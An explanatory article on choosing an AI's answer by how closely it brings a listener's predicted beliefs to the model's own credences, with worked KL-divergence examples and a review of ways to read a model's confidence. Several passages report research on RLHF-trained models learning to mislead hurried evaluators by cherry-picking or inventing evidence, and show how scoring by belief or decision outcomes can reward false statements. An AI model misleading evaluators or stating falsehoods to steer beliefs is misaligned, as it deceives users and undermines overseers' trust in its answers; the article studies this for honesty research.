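# Choosing an AI's answer by how close it brings a listener's beliefs to the model's own

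## What the method does, with a first example

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can usually answer a question with many possible sentences. One way to choose among them is to predict what the listener (the person asking) would believe after each sentence, and pick the one that leaves those beliefs closest to the model's own. The listener's opinion of the answer plays no part in the choice. Researchers in linguistics, psychology and machine learning have separately published most parts of this method, but nobody seems to have trained a language model on exactly this criterion.

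### The trouble with rewarding convincing answers

People often ask an AI a question because they cannot answer it themselves, and for the same reason they cannot check the AI's answer. Developers still rely heavily on human approval to train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If the raters approve of a wrong answer that sounds right, the training reinforces whatever made it sound right.

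Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far this goes. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human judgement, and hired people to judge the results under a time limit. After training, approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, and approval of the answers by 6.0 or 9.4 points depending on the reward, while correctness barely changed. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training with a reward built for the question-answering task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for a wrong choice. Evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so these figures apply to hurried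 judges, but people who lack the expertise to check an answer are in much the same position.

Getting to know an assistant does not solve the problem by itself. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 reasoning questions, then had them discuss five with an AI assistant whose track record the researchers controlled. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation came to follow a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Jones and colleagues count the two as equally persuasive.

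The evidence on explanations is more mixed. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found, with 589 participants, that deceptive AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate and honest ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates exam problems that were too hard for them, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. They describe explanations that defend the AI's answer as "persuasive but not informative", but their figures are milder. Such an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 60.9% to 75.0%, and acceptance of wrong ones only from about 54% to about 57% (arithmetic from their totals). An explanation that argued both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%. So explanations can help people, but their wording matters a good deal.

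Rewarding correct answers on questions that developers can check does not guarantee honest answers to the rest, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One system might report what it believes while another reports what human evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both systems receive full reward, so no feedback based only on behaviour can guarantee that training produces the honest one.

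The failure also shows up as a gap between the model's confidence in an answer and the reader's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, took a model's confidence from its internal probabilities, showed people only the explanation it wrote, and asked them how likely the answer was to be right. In their illustration, the model's confidence is 0.46 and the reader's is 0.95. People in the experiments tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length added no accuracy. The gap narrowed when the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that low-confidence answers sounded unsure. Belief matching scores each possible answer by this gap and picks the one with the smallest.

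### Four ingredients and a rule

The method starts with the model's credences, which are its degrees of belief in outcomes, written as probabilities between 0 and 1. If the only possibilities are that a part is sound or unsound, and the model gives 0.9 to "the part is sound", it must give 0.1 to "the part is unsound".

The method also needs a set of candidate answers to choose from and a listener model, which is a rule or program that predicts the listener's credences after a given answer. Statisticians call the listener's credences before hearing the answer the prior, and the credences afterward the posterior. The listener model may be as simple as a table that lists one probability for "probably" and another for "almost certainly", or as elaborate as a second language model that simulates the listener.

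The fourth ingredient is a divergence, a formula that takes two sets of credences over the same outcomes and returns one number. The number is zero when the sets are identical and positive otherwise.

For each candidate answer, the listener model predicts the listener's posterior. The candidate's belief-matching score is the divergence between that posterior and the AI's own credences. The system gives the answer with the lowest score.

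Most of the difficulty is in choosing the divergence. The usual choice, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is based on surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that someone gave to what turned out to be true. Surprisal is therefore high when someone is confident and wrong. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), a paper on conversation, uses the same quantity, $-\log P(x)$, to measure how unexpected a message or an utterance is. Suppose a listener gives a probability of 0.8 to the part being sound. With natural logarithms, which measure surprisal in nats, the listener's surprisal is $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ if the part is sound and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ if it is not.

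Write $m(x)$ for the model's credence in outcome $x$, and $l_a(x)$ for the listener's credence in it after answer $a$. The forward KL divergence is

$$D(m \,\|\, l_a) = \sum_x m(x)\,\log\frac{m(x)}{l_a(x)}$$

For each outcome, the formula divides the model's credence by the listener's, takes the logarithm, and multiplies it by the model's credence. It then adds up the results. The sum is how much higher the listener's average surprisal would be than the model's if outcomes occurred with the probabilities the model assigns.

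The reverse KL divergence exchanges the two distributions:

$$D(l_a \,\|\, m) = \sum_x l_a(x)\,\log\frac{l_a(x)}{m(x)}$$

Here the sum is weighted by the listener's credences, so it gives the model's extra surprisal if outcomes occurred as often as the listener expects. Neither quantity can be negative, and both are zero when the model and listener agree exactly. However, the two can have different values and can rank two answers differently.

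The forward formula comes from the study of human conversation. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes a family of mathematical models of how speakers and listeners reason about each other. In these models, the speaker prefers the utterance that best aligns the listener's beliefs with the speaker's own. Stuart Armstrong made a related proposal for AI in his 2017 post *True understanding comes from passing exams*, in which an AI earns its reward when a person it has briefed correctly answers a randomly chosen question.

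### The worked example

Suppose the owner of an old machine asks whether a part is sound. The model has read the inspection data and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "the part is sound". The owner has no idea, so the owner's prior is 0.5. The model has two candidate answers. According to the listener model, "it is probably sound" would raise the owner's probability to 0.8, and "it is almost certainly sound" would raise it to 0.97.

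The forward KL for "probably" is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.106 - 0.069 = 0.037$$

and for "almost certainly" it is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.97} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.03} = -0.067 + 0.120 = 0.053$$

The lower score wins, so the owner hears "probably". Now exchange the distributions. The reverse KL for "probably" is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = 0.044$$

and for "almost certainly"

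$$0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.9} + 0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.1} = 0.037$$

and the owner hears "almost certainly". The table adds a row for silence, which leaves the owner at the prior.

| Answer | Owner's credence that the part is sound | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is probably sound" | 0.80 | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| "It is almost certainly sound" | 0.97 | 0.053 | 0.037 |
| No answer | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.511 |

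The two columns differ only in the order of the two distributions. Forward KL favours the hedged answer, which leaves the owner's credence more spread out, while reverse KL favours the confident one. Roughly speaking, forward KL penalises "almost certainly" for lowering the owner's estimate of a 10% risk to 3%, and reverse KL penalises "probably" for raising it to 20%. Both sentences are far better than silence, and the difference between them is small (0.016 nats under forward KL and 0.008 under reverse KL).

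The conflict arises only because neither sentence would give the owner a posterior of 0.9. Call a posterior attainable if at least one candidate would produce it. If the candidates included "there is a 90% chance that it is sound", and the owner accepted that figure, then 0.9 would be attainable. That sentence would score zero in both directions, so there would be no need to choose between them.

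The result also depends on the assumption that this listener reads "probably" as 0.8 and "almost certainly" as 0.97. People vary in how they read such words. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces survey medians of 70% for "probably" and 95% for "almost certain", and *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which pools several older studies, puts "almost certain" at 0.92. With the survey medians, "probably" scores 0.116 forward and 0.154 reverse, and "almost certainly" scores 0.021 and 0.017 (arithmetic), so the confident answer now wins in both directions by a wide margin. Changing the listener model by ten points for one word and two for the other removes the disagreement, so arguing about which divergence is right is worth little until someone has checked how the actual listener reads the words.

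The belief-matching score measures how far a listener's beliefs remain from the model's after an answer. It is easy to confuse with a measure of how much the answer changes the listener's beliefs. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) measures that change with the KL divergence between a listener's prior and posterior, to model how relevant an utterance is. By that measure, a sentence that moved the owner from 0.5 to 0.03 would score the same as one that moved the owner from 0.5 to 0.97, since both change the owner's belief by the same amount. Their belief-matching scores would be very different, because the two sentences leave the owner at different distances from the model's belief.

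### Matching the model and matching the truth

Neither formula includes the actual condition of the part. Suppose the part has a crack that the inspection missed. "Probably" still gets a forward score of 0.037, much better than the 0.368 for silence. But it raises the owner's belief in something false from 0.5 to 0.8, so the owner's surprisal on discovering the crack is 1.61 nats, compared with 0.69 after silence. The method worked as intended because it passed on the model's opinion, even though that opinion was wrong.

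Whether the model's credences are worth passing on depends on its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always predicts with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can know in advance which of its answers are right. By the same reasoning, if a perfectly calibrated model gives 0.9 to each of ten parts, about one of them can be expected to fail. Belief matching can only keep the listener from being much more or much less sure than the model is, and does not improve the model's record.

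A badly calibrated model is worse, because conveying what it believes can mean conveying something false. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels and is very confident of one of them. A hedge based on how often such claims are true would help the listener but misrepresent the model's own confidence. A belief-matching system that uses the model's raw credences would try to make the listener as confident of the falsehood as the model is. Its designers could first correct the credences using the model's past record, but the listener's beliefs would then end up close to the corrected forecast instead of the model's own beliefs. Friedl and colleagues similarly distinguish honesty, which they define as accurately reporting one's beliefs, from truthfulness.

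Belief matching is not quite honesty in that sense either, because the score depends on where the listener's beliefs end up, not on whether the sentence is literally true. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a speaker may choose the message most likely to have the desired effect whether or not it is true, for instance by overstating their confidence. If the owner distrusts machines and discounts everything they say, "I have examined the part myself and it is sound" might bring the owner to exactly 0.9 and so get a perfect score of zero, although the model has only read a report. *True understanding comes from passing exams* leaves open whether an AI should allow for human biases by giving people inaccurate information that leaves them with a more accurate impression. Under a bare belief-matching score, the inaccurate sentence is chosen whenever it is among the candidates and no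 true one scores as low.

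## Deciding which outcomes the beliefs are about

The machine owner's question had two possible answers, sound and unsound, so each divergence was a sum of two terms. For most questions, it is less clear which outcomes to include. Someone who asks whether a treatment lowers the incidence of cancer probably also wants to know whether people who take it live longer, but the divergence includes that only if longer life is on the list of outcomes. The designers have to write this list, or a rule that produces it, before they can score any answer, and a different list can change which answer scores best.

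### How a second variable changes the score

Suppose the model gives 0.9 to the treatment lowering the incidence of cancer. Because of the side effects, its credence in patients living longer is only 0.2 if the incidence falls, and 0.1 if it does not. There are two candidate answers:

- The short answer is "it very probably lowers the incidence of cancer". It brings the listener to exactly 0.9 on the incidence. But the listener assumes that less cancer means a longer life, and gives 0.8 to patients living longer if the incidence falls.
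- The long answer is "it probably lowers the incidence of cancer, but patients who take it probably do not live longer". It leaves the listener at 0.8 on the incidence, and at 0.25 on longer life if the incidence falls.

If the incidence does not fall, the listener agrees with the model's 0.1 after either answer. Multiplying these numbers gives a credence for each combination.

| Outcome | Model | Listener after the short answer | Listener after the long answer |
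|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence falls, patients live longer | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Incidence falls, patients do not live longer | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Incidence does not fall, patients live longer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Incidence does not fall, patients do not live longer | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| **Forward KL, incidence only (nats)** | | 0 | 0.037 |
| **Forward KL, all four outcomes (nats)** | | 0.749 | 0.043 |

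The short answer scores perfectly on the question asked and very badly on the larger list. Swapping the distributions doesn't fix this, because reverse KL over the four outcomes gives 0.749 and 0.050.

The KL chain rule shows where the extra 0.749 comes from. Call the incidence $x$ and survival $y$. The credence in a combination is the credence in $x$ times the credence in $y$ given $x$, so $m(x,y) = m(x)\,m(y|x)$, and the same holds for the listener. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the divergence splits into two parts:

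$$D\big(m(x,y)\,\|\,l_a(x,y)\big) = D\big(m(x)\,\|\,l_a(x)\big) + \sum_x m(x)\,D\big(m(y|x)\,\|\,l_a(y|x)\big)$$

The left-hand part is the divergence on the question asked. The right-hand part is the average divergence on survival once the incidence is known, weighted by the model's credences. The left-hand part is zero for the short answer. If the incidence falls, the model's credence of 0.2 against the listener's 0.8 gives a divergence of 0.832, which contributes 0.749 after weighting by 0.9. Neither part can be negative, so adding a variable to the list can raise a score but never lower it.

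By the same rule, designers can safely leave out $y$ under forward KL if no candidate changes what the listener believes about $y$ given $x$, because the right-hand part is then the same for every candidate. Under reverse KL, leaving out $y$ can still change the ranking, because the right-hand part is weighted by the listener's credences in $x$, which depend on the answer. Suppose a hedged answer brings the listener to 0.8 on the incidence, a confident one brings the listener to 0.97, and both leave the mistaken 0.8 about survival unchanged. On the incidence alone, reverse KL favours the confident answer, as it did for the machine part, with a score of 0.037 against 0.044 for the hedged one. When survival is included, it favours the hedged answer, with 0.710 against 0.843, because a listener who is less sure that the incidence falls also relies less on the mistaken belief about survival.

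### What to put on the list

The simplest list is the set of possible answers to the literal question. It is short, the listener chose it, and developers may be able to check the model's record on it. Linguists call much the same idea the question under discussion. In one strict theory, a reply is relevant only if it rules out at least one possible answer, so "it's cloudy" is irrelevant to "is it going to rain?".

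Warstadt and Agha, in *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse*, compared that theory with two measures based on probabilities. The first was entropy reduction, which is how much a reply lowers a person's entropy. Entropy is the surprisal the person should expect, by their own credences, on learning the answer. The second was the KL divergence between the listener's posterior and prior. They wrote 150 short dialogues around ten yes-or-no questions. Some participants estimated the probability of "yes" before the reply, others estimated it afterward, and others rated how helpful the reply was.

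The ratings covered the whole scale, which counts heavily against the all-or-nothing theory, but neither KL nor entropy reduction predicted them well. Their rank correlations with helpfulness were 0.37 and 0.34, compared with 0.57 for the posterior alone and 0.54 for the plain difference between posterior and prior. A reply that moves someone from 80% to 20% leaves them as uncertain as before, so entropy reduction wrongly scores it zero. KL is low for replies that confirm what the listener already suspected, though participants often found such replies very helpful. The posterior did better partly because the researchers wrote no replies that pointed towards "no". These results don't test belief matching directly, because neither measure includes the speaker's credences.

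In one dialogue that bears on the choice of outcomes, a burglar wonders whether anyone is inside a house and hears that if there are two cars in the driveway, someone is home. The estimated probability of "yes" rose only from 0.30 to 0.44, yet participants rated the reply 0.89 for helpfulness. Warstadt and Agha suggest that it helps by telling the burglar how to find out. In terms of the chain rule, the reply mostly changes the burglar's credence that someone is home *given two cars*, and a list containing only "home" and "not home" can't represent that change.

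A designer could instead list everything the listener cares about. This would catch the false impression about survival and any other that an answer might leave. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers and twenty have more than a million, and the method needs the model's credence and the listener's predicted credence for each one. A list that includes everything also gives no priority to what matters. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. Without some notion of relevance, telling the friend about a passing cloud would count as just as informative as mentioning an oncoming car.

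That is a reason to list whatever is relevant to the listener's decision. A patient deciding whether to take the treatment needs to know about survival. With survival as the only variable, the short answer scores 0.634 and the long one 0.003. Someone forecasting demand for cancer wards may need only the incidence, and the short answer serves them perfectly.

### Beliefs or decisions

One could go further and score an answer only by how well the listener then chooses. Sumers and colleagues simulated this in a game where an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The speaker knows all these values and the listener knows none. The speaker sends one message, such as "green is worth 2", and the listener picks one of three objects.

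They compared three speakers. The belief speaker tries to raise the listener's credence in the true state of the world. For a speaker who is certain, this is forward KL matching, because the formula reduces to the listener's surprisal at the truth. The belief speaker always told the truth, but it picked among the true messages at random, whether or not they concerned the objects on offer. The action speaker picks the best object and tries to get the listener to choose it. The combined speaker maximises the value the listener can expect from choosing an object based on the beliefs the message produces.

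| Speaker | Messages that were true | Average value of the listener's choice | Average value if the listener reuses the message on other sets of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

Scoring by decisions more than doubled the listener's immediate gain, mostly through false messages that exaggerated a value in a useful direction. Those false beliefs were slightly worse than true ones for later choices. When the speakers had to prepare the listener for all nine objects in the game instead of three, the combined speaker told the truth 53% of the time, and its messages earned the listener 0.95 on average across sets of three. A combined speaker that always sent its best message told the truth 49% of the time with three objects in view and every time with all nine, where it earned the listener 1.28. The listeners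 were simulated and believed whatever they heard, so the results are weak evidence about people. But they suggest that a designer who scores by decisions should count many possible decisions, including ones the listener has not yet faced.

People seem to care about both truth and usefulness. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, ran two experiments with a similar game and found that participants pursued both goals together. When the goals conflicted, participants traded one against the other by degrees and did not put either first. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, write the trade-off as

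$$U = \lambda\,U_{\text{helpfulness}} + (1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{honesty}}$$

where helpfulness is the expected value of the listener's choice, honesty is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. In their version the objects are mushrooms, and the listener's best choice is a spotted one. If spots are worth 1, then "spots are +1" is true and helpful, and "spots are +2" is false but also helpful. "Green is +2" is true but useless to someone with no green mushrooms to choose from.

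Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a code version of the 2023 model, lists a $\lambda$ of 0.55 for participants in the first experiment who were not steered towards truth or relevance, 0.35 for those steered towards truth, and 0.85 for those steered towards relevance. The corresponding values for the second experiment are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.90. $\lambda$ therefore depends a good deal on the task and the instructions, so designers have no single human value to copy.

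The honesty term in this formula depends on whether the sentence is true. A belief-matching system could replace it with a score for how close the listener's credences come to the model's, and keep the helpfulness term for usefulness. Designers would still need to watch the balance between the two terms. When Liu and colleagues had language models from 2023 and 2024 play the game, letting the smaller models reason before answering made them more helpful but often less honest.

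### Weighting outcomes by importance

A designer who does not want to drop any outcomes might keep the full list and give the important ones more weight. The obvious way is to multiply each term of the forward KL by a weight $w(x)$:

$$\sum_x w(x)\,m(x)\,\log\frac{m(x)}{l_a(x)}$$

A score is proper if the sender does best by giving the listener exactly the sender's own credences whenever it can. Forward KL is proper, but *Attention to Entropic Communication* (Enßlin, Weidinger and Frank, 2024) explains that weighting it does not work, because the weighted version is not proper unless all the weights are equal.

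Two outcomes are enough to see why. Go back to the machine part, which the model thinks is sound with credence 0.9, and suppose that overlooking a crack is nine times as serious as overlooking a sound part. The weights are then 1 for "sound" and 9 for "unsound". If $l$ is the owner's credence that the part is sound, the only pieces of the score that depend on the answer are

$$-(1 \times 0.9)\ln l \;-\; (9 \times 0.1)\ln(1-l)$$

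Both coefficients equal 0.9, so the minimum is at $l = 0.5$. In general, the score is lowest when the listener's credences are proportional to $w(x)\,m(x)$. The weights were meant to make the system more careful about cracks, but they reward it when the owner's credence in a crack is five times the model's. The owner starts at 0.5, so the system scores best by saying nothing, even when it could state the model's exact probability.

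Enßlin and colleagues repair the measure by applying the weights to both sets of credences before comparing them. Multiply each of the model's credences by its weight, then divide by the total so that they add up to 1 again:

$$m^{w}(x) = \frac{w(x)\,m(x)}{\sum_{x'} w(x')\,m(x')}$$

We then do the same to the listener's credences and take the forward KL between the two results. In the example, the model's 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.5 and 0.5, and so do the credences of an owner who agrees with the model.

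| Answer | Owner's credence that the part is sound | Forward KL | Weighted terms | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a 90% chance that it is sound" | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "It is probably sound" | 0.80 | 0.037 | −0.518 | 0.080 |
| "It is almost certainly sound" | 0.97 | 0.053 | 1.016 | 0.192 |
| No answer | 0.50 | 0.368 | −0.919 | 0.511 |

The repaired version ranks the exact statement first again and still reflects the importance of the crack, since the gap between "probably" and "almost certainly" grows from 0.016 to 0.112 nats. The repair works because anyone who knows the weights can divide them out and recover the original credences, so two sets of weighted credences match only if the originals do. This requires every weight to be above zero. If "unsound" had a weight of zero, both weighted distributions would put all their probability on "sound", and every answer would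 score zero.

The difference can be much larger when the listener cannot hold the sender's exact beliefs. Enßlin and colleagues imagine a sender whose beliefs about a quantity have two peaks, at −1 and +1, and a listener who can only form a belief with one peak. Larger values of the quantity get steadily larger weights. As this increase gets steeper, the repaired measure moves the listener's belief onto the more important peak, at +1. The simple weighted sum keeps moving it higher, past +1, to values the sender considers very unlikely.

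They also ask where the weights should come from. A sender who knows exactly what the receiver wants need only convey the parts of its beliefs that affect the receiver's action. If the sender knows only how large the loss from a wrong action would be in each situation, then under their assumptions those losses are the weights, and the sender should try to bring the receiver's weighted credences close to its own. Strictly, this argument leads to a squared difference between the two sets of weighted credences. To get the logarithmic formula, they must also assume that the receiver will judge the sender by the weighted credence it gave to whatever actually happens.

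Designers can also emphasise a whole variable, such as survival, by adding its divergence again to the divergence over the full list. When survival's divergence is added once more, the short answer about the treatment scores 1.383 and the long one 0.046. The sum is still proper, because each part is zero when the listener agrees with the model completely.

### The cost of length

A longer list gives longer answers more chances to win. Each extra topic on which the listener disagrees with the model adds to the score, and a sentence that corrects the disagreement removes that addition, however small it is. With nothing to stop it, the system would choose a page of minor corrections over a clear sentence. The usual remedy in models of conversation is a cost for effort. Linglib subtracts a cost $C(u)$ from the value of each utterance $u$, with a default of zero. A belief-matching score is better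 when lower, so the cost goes on as an addition:

$$\text{score}(a) = D(m\,\|\,l_a) + c \times \text{length}(a)$$

The penalty $c$ is the number of nats of agreement that each word must add to be worth including. "There is a 90% chance that it is sound" has nine words and "it is probably sound" has four, so the exact statement scores higher only if $c$ is below about 0.007 nats per word. Above about 0.083, the penalty for even "it is probably sound" exceeds its gain in agreement, and the system says nothing. The long answer about the treatment has nine more words than the short one. It scores higher on the full list if $c$ is below about 0.078, but on the incidence alone it scores lower even if $c$ is zero.

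## Reading the model's own credences

Every score so far has started from a number, such as 0.9 for "the part is sound", but a language model has no list of such numbers. Designers can take them from the model's next-word probabilities, its answers to a repeated question, a percentage it states, or its internal activity. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge, so in practice "the model's credence" means whatever the chosen procedure returns. Different procedures can return quite different numbers for the same model.

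### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Designers can ask "Is the part sound? Answer yes or no" and look up the probabilities of the two words. If "yes" has 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, with the rest spread over other tokens, dividing both by their total of 0.80 gives credences of 0.9 and 0.1. This takes only one run of the model, but it requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider gives.

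The method measures how likely the model is to produce certain words, which is not quite the same as its credence in a claim. For example, "1961" and "August 4, 1961" give the same year of birth, but the model splits its probability between them. A yes-or-no format mostly avoids this problem, although the result may still depend on the question's wording.

Long answers are harder. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out many steps of reasoning before they answer. One of their measures takes the $k$ most probable tokens at each position and averages minus the logarithm of their probabilities:

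$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(j)$$

If one token takes nearly all the probability, the other candidates are very improbable, so $C$ is large. The researchers average $C$ over a step of reasoning, divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. This score rises with the model's confidence, but a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of anything, so it can't be used as $m(x)$ without further conversion.

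Training can also make the probabilities less reliable. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites growing evidence that models are well calibrated after learning to predict large amounts of text, but become overconfident when they are then trained as assistants. Designers could read the probabilities from the earlier version of the model, but then answers would be chosen to bring the listener's beliefs closer to those of a different model from the one answering.

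### Repeated sampling

Designers can ask the same question many times and count the answers instead of looking inside the model. This works because a model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so its answers vary. Suppose the machine starts making a noise and the owner asks which part is causing it. The designers collect 50 separate answers and group them by meaning, so that "a worn bearing" and "it's the bearing" count as the same.

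| Meaning | Answers | Credence | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bearing | 31 | 0.62 | 0.069 | 0.48–0.74 |
| The belt | 14 | 0.28 | 0.063 | 0.17–0.42 |
| The gearbox | 5 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.04–0.21 |

The credence $p$ is the share of the $n$ answers. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the typical distance between $p$ and the share that endless sampling would give. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better for small counts than adding and subtracting two standard errors. Halving the standard errors would take four times as many answers.

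These errors are large enough to change which sentence is chosen. In the first example, "it is probably sound" left the owner's credence at 0.8 and "it is almost certainly sound" left it at 0.97. Forward KL is lower for "probably" if the model's credence is below 0.908 and for "almost certainly" if it is above. A model that answers "sound" 90% of the time in the long run will give that answer at least 46 times in about 43% of 50-sample experiments, and the designers would then choose the wrong sentence. This mistake increases the divergence by only 0.016 nats, because the two sentences are nearly tied. Reverse KL switches at 0.896, so the two directions select different sentences only between 0.896 and 0.908. The standard error with 50 samples is more than three times the width of that range, and 45 out of 50 is the only count that falls within it.

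An outcome that never comes up causes a different problem. If the motor is not the cause in any of the 50 answers, its estimated credence is zero, and reverse KL becomes infinite for any listener who gives the motor even a small chance. But the model's true rate of giving that answer could still be nearly 6%. A common fix is to add one to every count, including the motor's, which gives 0.593, 0.278, 0.111 and 0.019.

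Grouping the answers needs a judge, usually another language model. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) checked 100 pairs of answers by hand and found that GPT-5 had correctly judged whether the two answers contradicted each other in 92% of cases. They measure the model's confidence in an answer as the share of other sampled answers that do not contradict it. This is sensible for a single answer, but the confidences in different answers need not form a probability distribution. Suppose 20 answers are "1961", 20 are "1964" and 10 are "in the 1960s". The confidence in 1961 and in 1964 is then 0.6 each, which adds up to 1.2. For belief matching, designers need mutually exclusive groups and a rule for dividing the vague answers among them.

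A deeper problem is that sampling measures how consistent a model's answers are, rather than how confident it is in them. A model with a credence of 0.9 in "sound" might sensibly give that answer every time, because it is the model's best guess, and the designers would then record a credence of 1. Yona and colleagues report that the usual training methods for assistants push models towards their most likely answers. The result also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sampled at a temperature of 1.0 to measure how much a model's answers varied, and at 0.1 to get its best answer. Designers who used 0.1 for both would conclude that the model was much more confident.

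Sampling also takes a lot of compute, especially for long answers. Gani and colleagues sampled 10 continuations, each up to 200 tokens long, at each of up to 20 steps in a chain of reasoning. One chain can therefore take up to 40,000 tokens, before a judge compares any of the continuations.

### Asking for a percentage

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This needs no special access and gives a number on the right scale, but the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its output, so it may not match the probabilities behind the answer.

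Jenane and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on general-knowledge questions. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, was 42%. Its stated uncertainty was also almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Asking it to reason about its uncertainty first reduced the calibration error to 34%.

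The researchers then trained the model to state an uncertainty close to one they had calculated from repeated samples. Their sampling method measures spread, $s$, which has no natural scale, so they first converted it into a probability of error with the formula $\sigma(As+B)$. Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and they fitted $A$ and $B$ on questions with known answers. Training reduced the calibration error to 7.2%, and from 32% to 3% on school mathematics problems that were not part of the training. A stated percentage can therefore be fairly accurate and take little compute, but a percentage learned this way is an estimate of how often such answers are wrong, which may differ from how strongly the model favours this particular answer.

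### Probing the activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a small program that designers train to predict something from them. To build a probe for truth, they collect statements they know to be true or false, record the model's activations on each one, and fit a formula that turns the activations into a probability that the statement is true. They can then apply the probe to statements nobody has checked. Running the probe takes little compute, but training it requires access to the model's internals and reliable labels.

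A probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the labels, but not that the model uses this information as a belief or that the same formula will work elsewhere. Yona and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which such probes generalised poorly to new material. They suspect that the activations often lack the information needed to separate truths from errors, though they acknowledge the opposing view that the information is there and researchers need better probes to find it.

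They also simulated the effect of this weakness, using a model that answers 75% of questions correctly and is well calibrated, but often has similar confidence in right and wrong answers. To cut the share of wrong answers from 25% to 5% by refusing doubtful questions, the model must also give up 52% of its right answers. With belief matching, it can hedge a doubtful answer instead of refusing. But if the model's credence is 0.75 for nearly everything, matching can at best give the listener the same undiscriminating credence.

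### Comparing the readings

Gani and colleagues applied three measures to the same chains of reasoning: the token measure, the sampling measure, and one that combines token probabilities with activations and carries confidence forward from step to step. The last column of the table shows how well each measure matched the confidence expressed in the model's wording, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Model | Reading | Average confidence | Match with wording |
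|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Activations | 0.730 | 0.771 |
| | Token probabilities | 0.766 | 0.784 |
| | Sampling | 0.682 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B | Activations | 0.813 | 0.734 |
| | Token probabilities | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| | Sampling | 0.760 | 0.674 |

Token probabilities make the first model look most confident and the second least confident. Part of the disagreement must come from the scales, since dividing by 8 is a convention. The measures also reflect confidence in steps of reasoning, not credence in a final answer. Still, the target would depend on which measure was chosen.

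The last column is a version of cMFG, short for conditional mean faithful generation. Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced this measure in 2024 to test whether a model's wording matches its confidence. It starts with the sampled confidence in each claim, $\text{conf}(A)$, defined as the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. A language model acting as judge then estimates the claim's decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, which is the probability a reader would give to it from the wording alone. The faithfulness of an answer $R$ containing $N$ claims is

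$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{A}\big|\text{dec}(A)-\text{conf}(A)\big|$$

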